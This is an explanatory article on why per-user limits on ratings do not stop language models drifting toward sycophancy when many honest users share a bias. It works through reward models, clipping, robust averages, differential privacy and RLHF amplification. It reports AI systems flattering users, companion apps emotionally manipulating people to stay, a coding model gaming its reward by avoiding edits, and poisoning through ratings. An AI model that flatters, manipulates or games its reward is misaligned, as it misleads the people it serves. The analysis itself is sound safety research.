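# Why per-user limits do not stop harmful drift from honest user feedback

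## How AI products learn from their users, and what a per-user limit does

Companies keep training the language models behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT after release, partly on how users react: the ratings they give, which of two answers they pick, and how often they come back. This gives outsiders a way to change the model. One defence is a *per-source limit* (or per-user limit), which restricts how much any one source can change the model by capping the number, size or weight of its ratings. A *source* is whoever the company attributes a piece of feedback to, usually one user account. The limit protects the model against a few people who try to steer it, but not against a preference that most users share. If most people rate flattering answers above frank ones, the model will learn to flatter even if each person stays far below the limit.

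Researchers disagree about how much of the flattery in today's models comes from user preferences. Whatever the answer, a per-user limit does not stop drift caused by a preference that many users share, because it only restricts how much influence each user has.

*Honest feedback* means ratings or behaviour that reflect what the user liked, with no aim of steering the model. A student who presses thumbs-up because an explanation of fractions made sense gives honest feedback, even if the explanation contained a mistake. A *shared bias* is a tendency in the same direction across many honest users. If a few thousand people each saw a warm comment and a blunt one on their own cover letter, more of them would probably prefer the warm one, whatever the quality of the letters. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with, praising or validating the user when the facts or the user's interests call for something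 else, as when an assistant lets a wrong date stand because the user sounded sure of it. *Drift* is a change in the model's behaviour that builds up over one or more updates without anyone having chosen it. An assistant has drifted if it opened one reply in fifty with a compliment in January and one in three by June, and nobody at the company wanted that. The best-known real case is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which the company withdrew in April 2025 because it had made ChatGPT too agreeable.

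### What counts as feedback

The most visible feedback tools are the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. Users can also choose between two answers side by side or write a comment. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and found that 76% had used the thumbs, 62.9% had given feedback after asking for a new answer, and 29% had written a comment. Most explicit feedback therefore comes without a reason, so a thumbs-up from someone who learned something looks the same in the data as one from someone who enjoyed the praise.

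According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation around a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also stores the whole conversation when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down.

Companies also learn from users' behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers experimented with five signals: whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes, a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and written feedback. The first signal is plentiful because users don't have to rate anything, but it is ambiguous because a user who writes back to complain has also continued the conversation.

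Written reactions are harder to turn into numbers. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a language model reads what the user wrote next and decides whether it is a clear verdict on the result. If it is, the model scores the assistant's attempt at 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (needs adjusting) or 0 (wrong). Sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort count as unclear and produce no score. This cautious rule discards a lot of what users do.

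*Engagement* is how much and how often people use a product, treated as a measure of its success or as a training signal. Chai Research runs a platform for chatting with AI characters. Its main measure is the share of new users who send at least one message on day 30. That takes a month to find out and exposes people to bad models in the meantime, so the company also uses average conversation length as a stand-in. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, though it does look at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

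Engagement can rise without benefiting the user. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) covers a working paper, co-authored by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, on companion apps that responded to users' goodbyes with emotionally manipulative messages. People stayed longer, and in some cases their engagement after the goodbye rose as much as 14-fold. A training signal based on message counts would treat those replies as successful.

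### From a rating to a new version

A rating changes nothing until training turns it into a *reward signal*, a score that training pushes the model to raise. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence for ChatGPT. The company starts from a model trained on large amounts of text, trains it further on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning: the model writes several responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. Several reward signals go into the score, covering among other things whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In the simplest case the total is a weighted sum,

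R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + …,

where x is the conversation so far, y is the answer, each r is one signal and each w is its weight. Adding a signal, or raising its weight, shrinks the relative influence of all the others.

There are two ways to get from user reactions to an r. The more common one in chat products goes through a *reward model*, a model trained on people's choices between answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Meta's version uses the Bradley–Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

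P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean that people are equally likely to choose either answer, and a one-point lead for A means that about 73% would choose A. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. As a result, r reflects whatever influenced people's choices, including reasons they would not defend if asked. For sycophancy, this effect is measured by the *reward gap*, the average reward of answers that agree with a user's mistake minus the average reward of answers that correct it. When the gap is above zero, training favours agreement.

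The other way uses the user's reaction directly as the reward, without a reward model. Cursor, a code editor, suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

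Meta's account is the fullest public description of the whole loop for a chat product, and it runs roughly like this:

1. The team logs conversations with the current version, filters them for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates and draws a sample.
2. Annotators compare pairs of answers. The team trains reward models on their choices, and smaller models that predict user signals such as a thumbs-up.
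3. The chat model goes through further training on selected good answers and then reinforcement learning against the reward model.
4. Candidates face *offline evaluation*, meaning fixed tests run on a model before users see it.
5. The survivors go into an *A/B test*, a trial in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of the rest. Meta typically gives each arm 10% of traffic and reads the result after a week.
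6. The winner becomes the product, and its conversations supply the next round.

Users' own signals play a limited part in steps 2 and 3. Nie and colleagues found them noisy, relied mainly on the annotators' choices, and used only two user signals (predicted continuation and predicted thumbs-up) to select training examples. Users have more influence at step 5, where engagement is the deciding measure, so a company could remove all thumbs ratings from its training data and still select for what users like. Of the eight versions that Meta deployed after its public launch, seven raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (roughly, the share of days on which a user shows up) and 19.4% in depth (the amount of use among people who show up at all).

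The breadth measure already contains a per-user limit. Each user scores 0 or 1 for each day, and the result is the average over users, so a person who sends a thousand messages in a day counts the same as one who sends a single message. Meta uses this number as a guide, so giving every user equal weight is compatible with training for whatever most users come back for.

How far a given reward moves the model depends on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard training pushes the model towards high-reward answers and away from its starting behaviour. Meta once applied too much, when training version 12. The reward model trained on user traffic scored that version's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for the versions that did well, but real users' engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60%.

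### Periodic and continuous updating

Most companies go through this loop slowly. With *periodic retraining*, a company collects feedback for weeks or months, then trains, tests and releases a new version. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after the model's launch in May 2024. With *continuous online updating*, the product learns from its users more or less as they work. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its suggestion model and collect the data for the next step. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that new versions of Composer, Cursor's model for larger coding tasks, come out as often as every five hours.

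Frequent releases have a technical reason. The standard method for this kind of training, the policy gradient, estimates how to improve a model from that model's own behaviour, so data collected before an update no longer matches the model, and collecting new data requires another release. This gives drift many more rounds to build up and people less time to review each one. Cursor runs automated tests before every Composer release, but problems have still got through. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it received no penalty for asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Without any user trying to cause it, the model learned to ask, and its rate of editing fell until the team noticed and changed the reward.

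Jackson and colleagues are not very worried about this. They argue that real users who are trying to get something done are hard to fool, and that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. This seems mostly right for code, because users soon notice when a program does not run. But the assumption that the reward captures what users want is much less safe for advice or comments on someone's poem, where people can be pleased with an answer that does them no good and may never find out.

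### Three kinds of per-source limit

Per-source limits address a threat that is older than chatbots. Van Roy and Yan, in their work on systems that recommend products based on other customers' ratings, describe a vendor who creates many online identities and uses each one to rate his own product highly and his competitors' poorly. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user can plant false content in a language model through prompts and ratings, although many had expected the mass of other people's feedback to dilute any one person's.

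The simplest limit is a cap on the number of ratings that count per account, which stops one person from gaining more influence by pressing the same button ten thousand times. Meta has a similar rule that no single character may supply more than 3% of the sampled conversations, but its purpose is variety and it does not limit how much any user contributes. Neither OpenAI nor the Cursor engineers describe a per-account cap in their posts, OpenAI's being the one on the GPT-4o update, so it is hard to know how widely companies use one.

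A cap on the number of contributions doesn't limit the size of each one, and one strange conversation can change a model much more than a hundred ordinary ones. *Clipping* limits the size. The training system calculates the change to the model that one user's data calls for and measures its length. If the length exceeds a fixed maximum, the system scales the change down to that maximum before adding it to everyone else's. Privacy researchers use the same technique to help keep any one person's data from leaving a recognisable trace. Clipping also limits steering, because a single account can move each update by at most a fixed amount, however extreme its content.

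Someone with a thousand accounts gets a thousand allowances under both rules. Reputation-based limits try to fix this by making accounts earn their influence. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, published in 2007 by Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami of the University of Michigan, describes the clearest example, the "influence limiter". The system makes predictions for a target user and records how much each rater's rating shifted the prediction for an item. When the target later rates that item, the system checks whether the shift made the prediction more or less accurate. The harm a rater can do on the next item is capped at the good they have done so far plus a small starting allowance, c/n. An attacker with n fake accounts can then do at most c total damage, whatever the honest users do.

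The drawback of this protection is that the system mostly ignores genuine newcomers' ratings until they have a record. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost per genuine rater grows in proportion to log(n/c), and that no system with the same guarantee can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. With c = 1, preparing for a million fake accounts instead of a thousand only doubles the loss. But the loss has no upper limit as the number of accounts grows, so no useful system can withstand an unlimited supply of fake accounts.

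Raters gain influence here when their ratings agree with the target's own later rating. This makes sense for films, where the aim is to predict what somebody will enjoy. Applied to an AI assistant's answers, the same rule would treat a rater who likes flattery as an accurate guide to a target who likes flattery, and the rater would gain influence with every flattering answer they both approve.

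## Theory: what a per-user limit bounds and what it leaves open

Suppose n users each score the same answer. The company clips the scores so that they all lie between −c and c, and then takes the average. The most one user can do is switch from one end of the range to the other, a change of 2c, and averaging divides that change by n. So the bounds are:

- one user can move the average by at most 2c/n
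- k colluding users can move it by at most 2ck/n

*Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (Lecué and Lerasle, 2017) gives a bound of the same form for a classifier's error rate, which is the average over N records when each mistake counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0. If |O| of the records are bad, they can shift this average by at most 2|O|/N, whatever they contain. The bound on users assumes one person per account. That is optimistic, since Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years, a figure cited in *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022).

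The honest users' average has no such bound below c. If they all like the same thing, the average is c, the top of the scale, and adding more users who agree doesn't lower it.

Suppose 10,000 users, with a per-user limit of c = 1, rate an answer that agrees with a mistake the user has made. If 60% rate it +1 and 40% rate it −1, the average is +0.2. One hundred attackers could move that average by at most 2 × 1 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.02. Cutting c to 0.1 reduces both numbers tenfold, the honest average to +0.02 and the attackers' maximum to 0.002. The honest users still have ten times the effect of the attackers, and the average is still positive.

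This holds for any c. If a share p of users rate the answer +c and the rest rate it −c, the average is c(2p − 1). Dividing by the attackers' maximum gives

(2p − 1)n / 2k,

and c has dropped out. The ratio also grows with n. With a million users and the same hundred attackers, the attackers can move the average by 0.0002, while the honest users still move it by 0.2.

A smaller c weakens the push towards agreement if the company changes no other setting. But it weakens, by the same factor, everything else the model learns from the ratings, including which answers were correct, so the company has a good reason to raise the weight on ratings to compensate.

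Clipping can also reverse the sign of the mean score, so that an answer that should be discouraged is rewarded. Suppose 60% of users mildly enjoy a flattering answer and rate it +0.2, while 40% think it harmful and rate it −1. The mean is −0.28, which would discourage the flattery. With c = 0.1, every score becomes +0.1 or −0.1, the mean becomes +0.02, and the flattery gets a small reward. The minority had outweighed the majority only because its ratings were stronger, and clipping removes that difference.

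Collecting more ratings doesn't help either, because averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers paid raters whose judgement shifts under stress. If a fraction f of judgements come from raters in that state, and the state changes the probability of preferring an answer by δ, the overall probability moves from p₀ to p₀ + fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the shift is three percentage points, whether there are a thousand raters or a million. The paper presents a hypothesis with illustrative numbers and no data, but the same arithmetic applies to any shared bias. With an even split of opinion, the random error in the measured share is about 1.6 points for 1,000 independent raters and 0.16 points for 100,000, so the three-point shift looks more like a solid finding as the sample grows.

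This can also happen when raters don't influence each other. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's model, clustering the raters leaves the shift at three points. It only makes the shift harder to measure, because 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

### Medians and trimmed means

Engineers who expect some bad data often replace the mean with a more robust average, usually the median (the middle score) or the trimmed mean (which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest). Here is what they give for the 10,000 users above, first when everyone is honest and then when 100 attackers who rate the answer −1 replace 100 users who would have rated it +1.

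| Rule | Everyone honest | With 100 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, c = 1 | +0.20 | +0.18 |
| Mean, c = 0.1 | +0.020 | +0.018 |
| Mean after trimming 10% from each end | +0.25 | +0.225 |
| Median | +1 | +1 |

The attackers don't move the median at all, but the median also turns a 60–40 split into complete approval. Trimming raises the mean because it removes 1,000 scores of −1 and 1,000 scores of +1, which leaves 3,000 against 5,000, so the minority loses a larger share of its votes than the majority. If the company trims 25% from each end, the mean rises to +0.4, and if it trims 40%, only +1s are left.

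Robust averages fail here because they assume that the honest majority is right. Statisticians measure robustness by the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of corrupted data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far off. For the mean of unbounded data it is practically zero, because one extreme value is enough. It is just over 10% for a mean that trims 10% from each end, by the formula in *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth*, and one half for the median.

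Davies and Gather (2005) prove in *Breakdown and groups* that bad data can move any *translation-equivariant* average arbitrarily far once they make up half the sample. An average is translation-equivariant if it rises by b when every score rises by b. Their example is a sample containing 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8, plus the same three numbers with a huge amount added. Nothing in the data marks which three are genuine, so any estimator that treats the two groups alike can end up arbitrarily far from the right ones. Lecué and Lerasle quote a rule of thumb: "when more than half data are bad, one cannot learn from good ones". If 60% of users approve of an answer that confirms their mistake, more than half the data are bad as evidence of the answer's quality.

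Davies and Gather note an exception: an estimator can have a breakdown point of 1 if the analyst already knows the range in which the true value lies, because the estimate never leaves that range. Ratings between −1 and +1 meet this condition, but that doesn't help, because +1 for a wrong answer is also within the range.

Translation equivariance is a problem even without a majority of bad raters. It means that adding a constant to every input adds the same constant to the estimate. This is sensible when converting a week of temperatures from Celsius to kelvin, which should raise their average by 273.15. But if every user gives flattering answers an extra 0.2, the mean, median and trimmed mean of those answers' ratings also rise by exactly 0.2, as does any other translation-equivariant estimator, however robust it is against attackers.

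Robust averages do help if only a minority of users are biased. Suppose 30% of users rate the agreeable answer +1 and the other 70% rate it 0 because they see nothing special in it. The mean is +0.3 and the median is 0, so the company should use the median. But a company looking only at the ratings can't tell whether a minority or a majority of users are biased.

The same assumption is built into robust methods for training a model on many machines at once. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, study a setting in which each of m machines holds s data points and a fraction α of the machines may send anything at all. In every round a central machine sends out the current model, the others reply with the change that their own data call for, and the central machine takes the median or trimmed mean of the replies, separately for each parameter. For one broad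 class of problems, no method can push the error below roughly

α/√s + 1/√(sm),

and the trimmed mean comes close to this. But the error here is the distance from the best model for the distribution that the honest machines draw their data from. If each machine stands for a user and that distribution favours flattery, then the best model for it flatters, and with more data the trained model gets closer to it.

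Allouah and colleagues designed a system for scoring very large numbers of items that has to meet two requirements. *Lipschitz resilience* means that removing any one voter changes a score by at most L, so F malicious voters can shift it by at most F·L. *Sparse unanimity* means that if all voters share a preference and enough of them take part, the system recovers that preference, even though each voter has scored only some of the items. A system that meets both requirements limits each user's influence, but it still has to reproduce a liking for flattery if all users share it and enough of them take part.

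The ordinary median isn't Lipschitz resilient, since with 5,000 votes on each side a single extra vote decides between −1 and +1. So Allouah and colleagues add a pull towards zero and choose the z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ|z − θᵢ|,

where θᵢ is voter i's score. In the 60–40 example there are 2,000 more positive voters than negative ones, and the solution is z = 2,000L until it reaches +1. With L = 0.0001 the result is +0.2, and a hundred attackers who join the vote lower it by only 0.01. Now let the product grow to 100,000 users with the same split of opinion. The surplus becomes 20,000 and the result goes all the way to +1, although the limit on each voter hasn't changed. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no resilient rule can guarantee to recover a preference that only a majority holds, so their promise covers unanimous preferences alone. As the example shows, a majority can still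 get its way without a guarantee.

Some experimental evidence supports the distinction between noise and shared bias. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) describes software that learns to predict human ratings by combining the scores of several automated judges. The researchers deliberately distorted the ratings it learned from. It tolerated some noise but did much worse when annotators consistently scored up to two points too high or too low, or squeezed their scores into a narrower range. With half the data contaminated, R², the share of the variation that the system explained, fell below 0.40. The biases were simulated and heavy, so we can infer little from this result about the size of the effect in a real product.

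### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a stricter kind of per-source limit, and comes with a mathematical guarantee. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, define it for a procedure M that involves some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets x and y that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S].

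With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11. If each rating counts as a record, someone who rates 40 answers has 40 times the ε allowance. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) therefore uses a *user-level* definition, which covers all of a person's preference labels together.

The guarantee weakens as the group grows. Dwork and Roth prove that a procedure with guarantee ε for one person has guarantee kε for a group of k. At ε = 0.1, ten people together can change a probability by a factor of up to e¹, or about 2.7. For a hundred people the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, which is no protection in practice. The group of users who like the agreeable answer is far larger, at 6,000.

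Differential privacy is designed to let researchers learn about a population without learning about an individual. Dwork and Roth's main example is a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. Differential privacy ensures that the study reaches this conclusion whether or not any particular smoker takes part. Dwork and Roth also point out that if a survey's entire population of cancer patients were replaced with healthy teenagers, the share who regularly run three miles a day ought to change. Users' preference for hearing that they are right is also a fact about a population, so a per-user limit does not stop a model from learning it.

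The random noise added for privacy doesn't hide the shared preference either. A standard way to make a clipped average private is to add noise with a typical size of 2c/(nε). In the example with ε = 0.1, that is 0.002, a hundredth of the shared preference of +0.2. The noise is also as likely to be negative as positive, so it doesn't correct a bias.

Differential privacy helps against a small number of attackers. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) proves that private learning methods resist tampering with the training data, but that this protection decays exponentially with the number of items altered. In one experiment where attackers could alter 100 items, the attack came closer to the best result the theory allows as the privacy guarantee weakened from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.5.

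### Heavy users

So far every user has had one score. When some people rate far more often than others, a per-user limit can correct honest drift. Suppose 500 enthusiasts each give 40 positive ratings, and the other 9,500 users give one rating each, averaging −0.1. The enthusiasts are 5% of the users but supply 68% of the ratings. Without a cap the mean is

(500 × 40 − 950) / 29,500 ≈ +0.65.

With one rating per user it is (500 − 950) / 10,000 = −0.045. The sign has changed, and nobody was attacking anything. The cap has to be tight, though:

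| Ratings counted per user | Mean |
|---|---|
| No cap (up to 40) | +0.65 |
| 10 | +0.28 |
| 5 | +0.13 |
| 2 | +0.005 |
| 1 | −0.045 |

A cap of ten may sound strict, but in this example it leaves the enthusiasts in charge.

The company can get the same −0.045 without discarding any ratings by averaging each person's ratings first and then averaging over people. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) gives a related result for private averages. Among the strategies it considers, the one with the smallest worst-case error sets how tightly to clip a user's values based only on how many values that user contributed.

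Whether the capped figure is better depends on what the company wants to know. One rating per user measures what the typical user likes, and the typical user may be biased. If the signs in the example are reversed, the 500 heavy users are professionals who mark down flattery and the other 9,500 users mildly enjoy it. The uncapped mean is then −0.65 and the capped mean is +0.045, so the cap creates the drift.

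### People who do not rate

Heavy users also distort A/B tests in a way that a cap can't fix. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) shows that heavy users can contribute significantly to the gap between what a short test finds and what happens after release, and proposes a resampling method to adjust for it. Someone who opens the app every day is certain to be in a one-week test, while someone who opens it once a month has roughly a one in four chance. Giving every participant equal weight doesn't correct for the people missing from the test.

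The same goes for ratings, where nearly everyone is missing. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, for nine weeks. They produced about 36,000 turns of conversation and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. Some of the missing ratings are probably harmless. *Constraining Participation* surveyed ChatGPT users, and of those who explained why they had not given feedback, 34.6% didn't know about the option and 26.9% lacked the time or interest. If whether people rate an answer doesn't depend on what they think of it, the ratings are a small but fair sample.

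A small sample weakens the protection against attackers because n in the formula is the number of people who rated, not the number who use the product. If 250 people rate an answer, one of them can move the average by 0.008, 40 times as much as with 10,000 raters. Allouah and colleagues point out that a single malicious voter can set the median wherever they like for items that no honest voter has scored.

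If silence does depend on what people think, the sample is also biased. Suppose 10,000 users split evenly, so that 5,000 would rate the agreeable answer +1, 5,000 would rate it −1, and the true average is zero. But 3% of the pleased users submit a rating, against 2% of the others. The company receives 150 positive ratings and 100 negative ones, and the average is +0.2, the same as in the first example, where 60% of all users did prefer agreement. Nobody has rated more than once, so a cap of one rating per user changes nothing. To find out that opinion is evenly split, the company would have to ask some of the 9,750 people who did not rate.

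## Theory: how a small shared bias becomes a large change in behaviour

Even if every user rated every answer exactly once, the ratings would only measure what people liked at the time. People sometimes change their minds after thinking about an answer or finding out whether its advice worked.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the company's problem to that of a party host. A guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips, and the host must decide whether to refill the bowl. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would usually be the right choice, but the host sees only that the bowl is nearly empty.

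They turn this into a model of someone looking through posts or videos one at a time. The user has an impulsive side (system 1) and a considered side (system 2). After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, the user still stays for one more item with probability p, because the last item appealed to system 1. An item is worth v on average to system 2 until it has had enough, and nothing after that. The same time spent elsewhere would be worth W. The average number of items per session, T, and the average net benefit to system 2, S, are then

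T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If S would be negative, the user stays away. Here are some values for v = 2 and W = 1:

| Version of the product | q | p | Items per session (T) | Net benefit (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds system 2's interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

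Session length is the same in the second and third versions, so a company that measures only session length can't distinguish them, although one is worth four times as much to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the company can change only p, the value that maximises session length leaves the user with no benefit. If p goes any higher, the user quits abruptly, after a period in which every change seemed to be an improvement. This happens even though the company in the model wants its users to be happy.

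The model describes social media feeds, and it assumes that users can judge accurately whether a visit is worth their time. This seems doubtful for an AI assistant that confirms people's mistakes, so users might not leave, and the company would miss that warning. However, Kleinberg and colleagues recognise that some changes make a product both harder to put down and more valuable, so that engagement and benefit rise together up to a point. Encouragement for a beginner probably works this way.

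Some evidence from AI training suggests that later judgements are better. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators see a simulation of the advice's outcome before they judge the advice. In three consultancy tasks, models trained this way were significantly more useful to people than models trained on immediate feedback, and people were still highly satisfied with them.

### Raters who share the mistake

Reflection doesn't help if the rater shares the user's false belief. Suppose a user thinks muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and asks an assistant to confirm it. A rater who also believes this will mark the confirming answer as correct, even after an hour's thought.

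In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) distinguish two reasons raters may prefer agreement. Raters may share the user's mistake, or they may know the user is wrong but still find a supportive answer kinder. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training against a reward model built from people's choices.) If shared mistakes matter a lot, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they always share their own misconceptions, while independent raters would sometimes know better. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic reward models.

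The conjecture matters for chat products, where the person who presses thumbs-up is nearly always the person who asked. Shapira and colleagues don't test it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that the preference for validating answers is weak overall and varies between datasets, but those datasets also differ in their raters and instructions.

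### From choices to a reward gap

Whatever the reason for the bias, the next step is the same. Suppose a user has made a false claim, and raters choose between an answer that agrees and an answer that corrects it. If 60% choose the agreeing answer, the Bradley–Terry formula requires σ(gap) = 0.6, so the reward gap is

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405.

The quantity on the left is the *log-odds* of the choice, which is zero for an even split and positive when more than half of the raters prefer agreement. Like an average rating, it depends on the split of opinion and not on the number of raters, so limiting each person to one comparison leaves the gap at 0.405.

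In practice, there are many possible agreeing and correcting answers. Shapira and colleagues define the bias in people's choices as the average log-odds over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. They prove (Theorem 4) that when the choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, or another formula of the same family that the company uses for training, the reward gap is positive exactly when this average is positive.

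This is a different condition from "most raters prefer agreement". Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are politely supportive, and raters prefer them to a correction 65% of the time. The tenth is so grovelling that raters prefer the correction 999 times out of 1,000. Raters then choose agreement in about 59% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is

0.9 × 0.619 + 0.1 × (−6.907) = −0.134,

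so the reward gap is negative. A few strong preferences for correction have outweighed many mild preferences for agreement.

Real choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly. The formula demands a kind of consistency: once we know how many people prefer A to B and B to C, it fixes how many must prefer A to C. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of four answers that breaks this rule, in which the average log-odds is +0.316 but the best-fitting reward gap is −0.066. They also prove that the misfit has to be fairly large for this to happen. If all the real and predicted choice shares lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the predictions are off by ε on average, then

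reward gap ≥ average log-odds − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

With the 60–40 split and δ = 0.2, the gap is certain to stay positive if the average error is below about 6.5 percentage points.

### From a reward gap to a change in behaviour

Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards high-reward answers. A *policy* is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each possible answer to a prompt. Shapira and colleagues assume that training looks for the policy with the highest value of

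average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting policy,

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The number β is the optimisation pressure. A large β makes it cheap to move away from the starting policy. The best policy under this objective has an exact formula:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(βr(x, y)) / Z,

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. So training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales.

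In the simplest case, all agreeing answers have the same reward, and all correcting answers have a reward 0.405 lower. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^0.405 = 1.5. A model that agrees with the false claim 30% of the time has odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. At β = 1 the odds become 0.64, a probability of 39%. The table shows how often the same model agrees for other splits of opinion.

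| Raters who prefer agreement | Reward gap | Agrees at β = 1 | at β = 5 | at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.405 | 22% | 5% | under 1% |
| 51% | +0.040 | 31% | 34% | 39% |
| 52% | +0.080 | 32% | 39% | 49% |
| 60% | +0.405 | 39% | 76% | 96% |

At β = 10, a 60–40 preference for agreement leads to almost complete agreement, and a 52–48 preference, which most people would call an even split, raises the model's rate of agreement from 30% to 49%. The mechanism works in either direction. If most raters prefer correction, as in the first row, the same training nearly eliminates agreement.

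The 51% row applies to attackers as well. If 10,000 users are evenly split, 100 attackers who replace users on the correcting side can raise the share to 51%. At β = 10 this moves the model from 30% to 39%. So training also magnifies the small influence that a per-user limit allows.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which training virtually disregards minority preferences. They propose a training method that makes the model's answers match the reward model's predicted split of opinion. If opinion on two answers split 60–40, the model would give the majority's answer 60% of the time. This protects the minority, but if the majority preferred agreement with a false claim, a model that began by agreeing 30% of the time would still end up agreeing 60% of the time.

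β has no natural value, because it depends on the scale of the rewards. Only the product of β and the gap matters. If a company halves every reward and doubles β, it gets exactly the same model.

Repeated updates have the same effect as a large β. Suppose each update starts from the previous version and uses β = 1, and users keep preferring agreement by 60 to 40. Each round multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, so the rate of agreement rises from 30% to 39%, then 49%, 59% and 68%. After ten rounds it reaches 96%, the same as after a single update with β = 10. No single step is larger than about ten percentage points, so a company that compares each version only with the one before it could approve all ten.

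### The general theorem

The example assumes that all agreeing answers have the same reward. Theorem 1 in the same paper removes this assumption and applies to any behaviour that we can score in an answer. For agreement, let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the false claim and 0 if it corrects it. Then

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance over answers from the starting policy. A covariance is positive if two quantities tend to be high together, so agreement increases exactly when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights e^(βr) than correcting ones. In the example with β = 1, the weights are 1.5 and 1, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.105, and Z is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.15. The change is 0.105 / 1.15, or about 9 percentage points, which matches the 39% above.

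The factor 0.3 × 0.7 in the covariance is p(1 − p), where p is the starting rate of agreement. It is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, is effectively safe from amplification. This is true if p is exactly zero, since reweighting can't create an answer that the model never gives. But a small p gives little protection under strong pressure. With a 60–40 preference, a model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time agrees 1.5% of the time at β = 1 and 37% at β = 10.

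For weak pressure the theorem reduces to a simpler rule, the mean-gap condition:

change ≈ β × p(1 − p) × reward gap.

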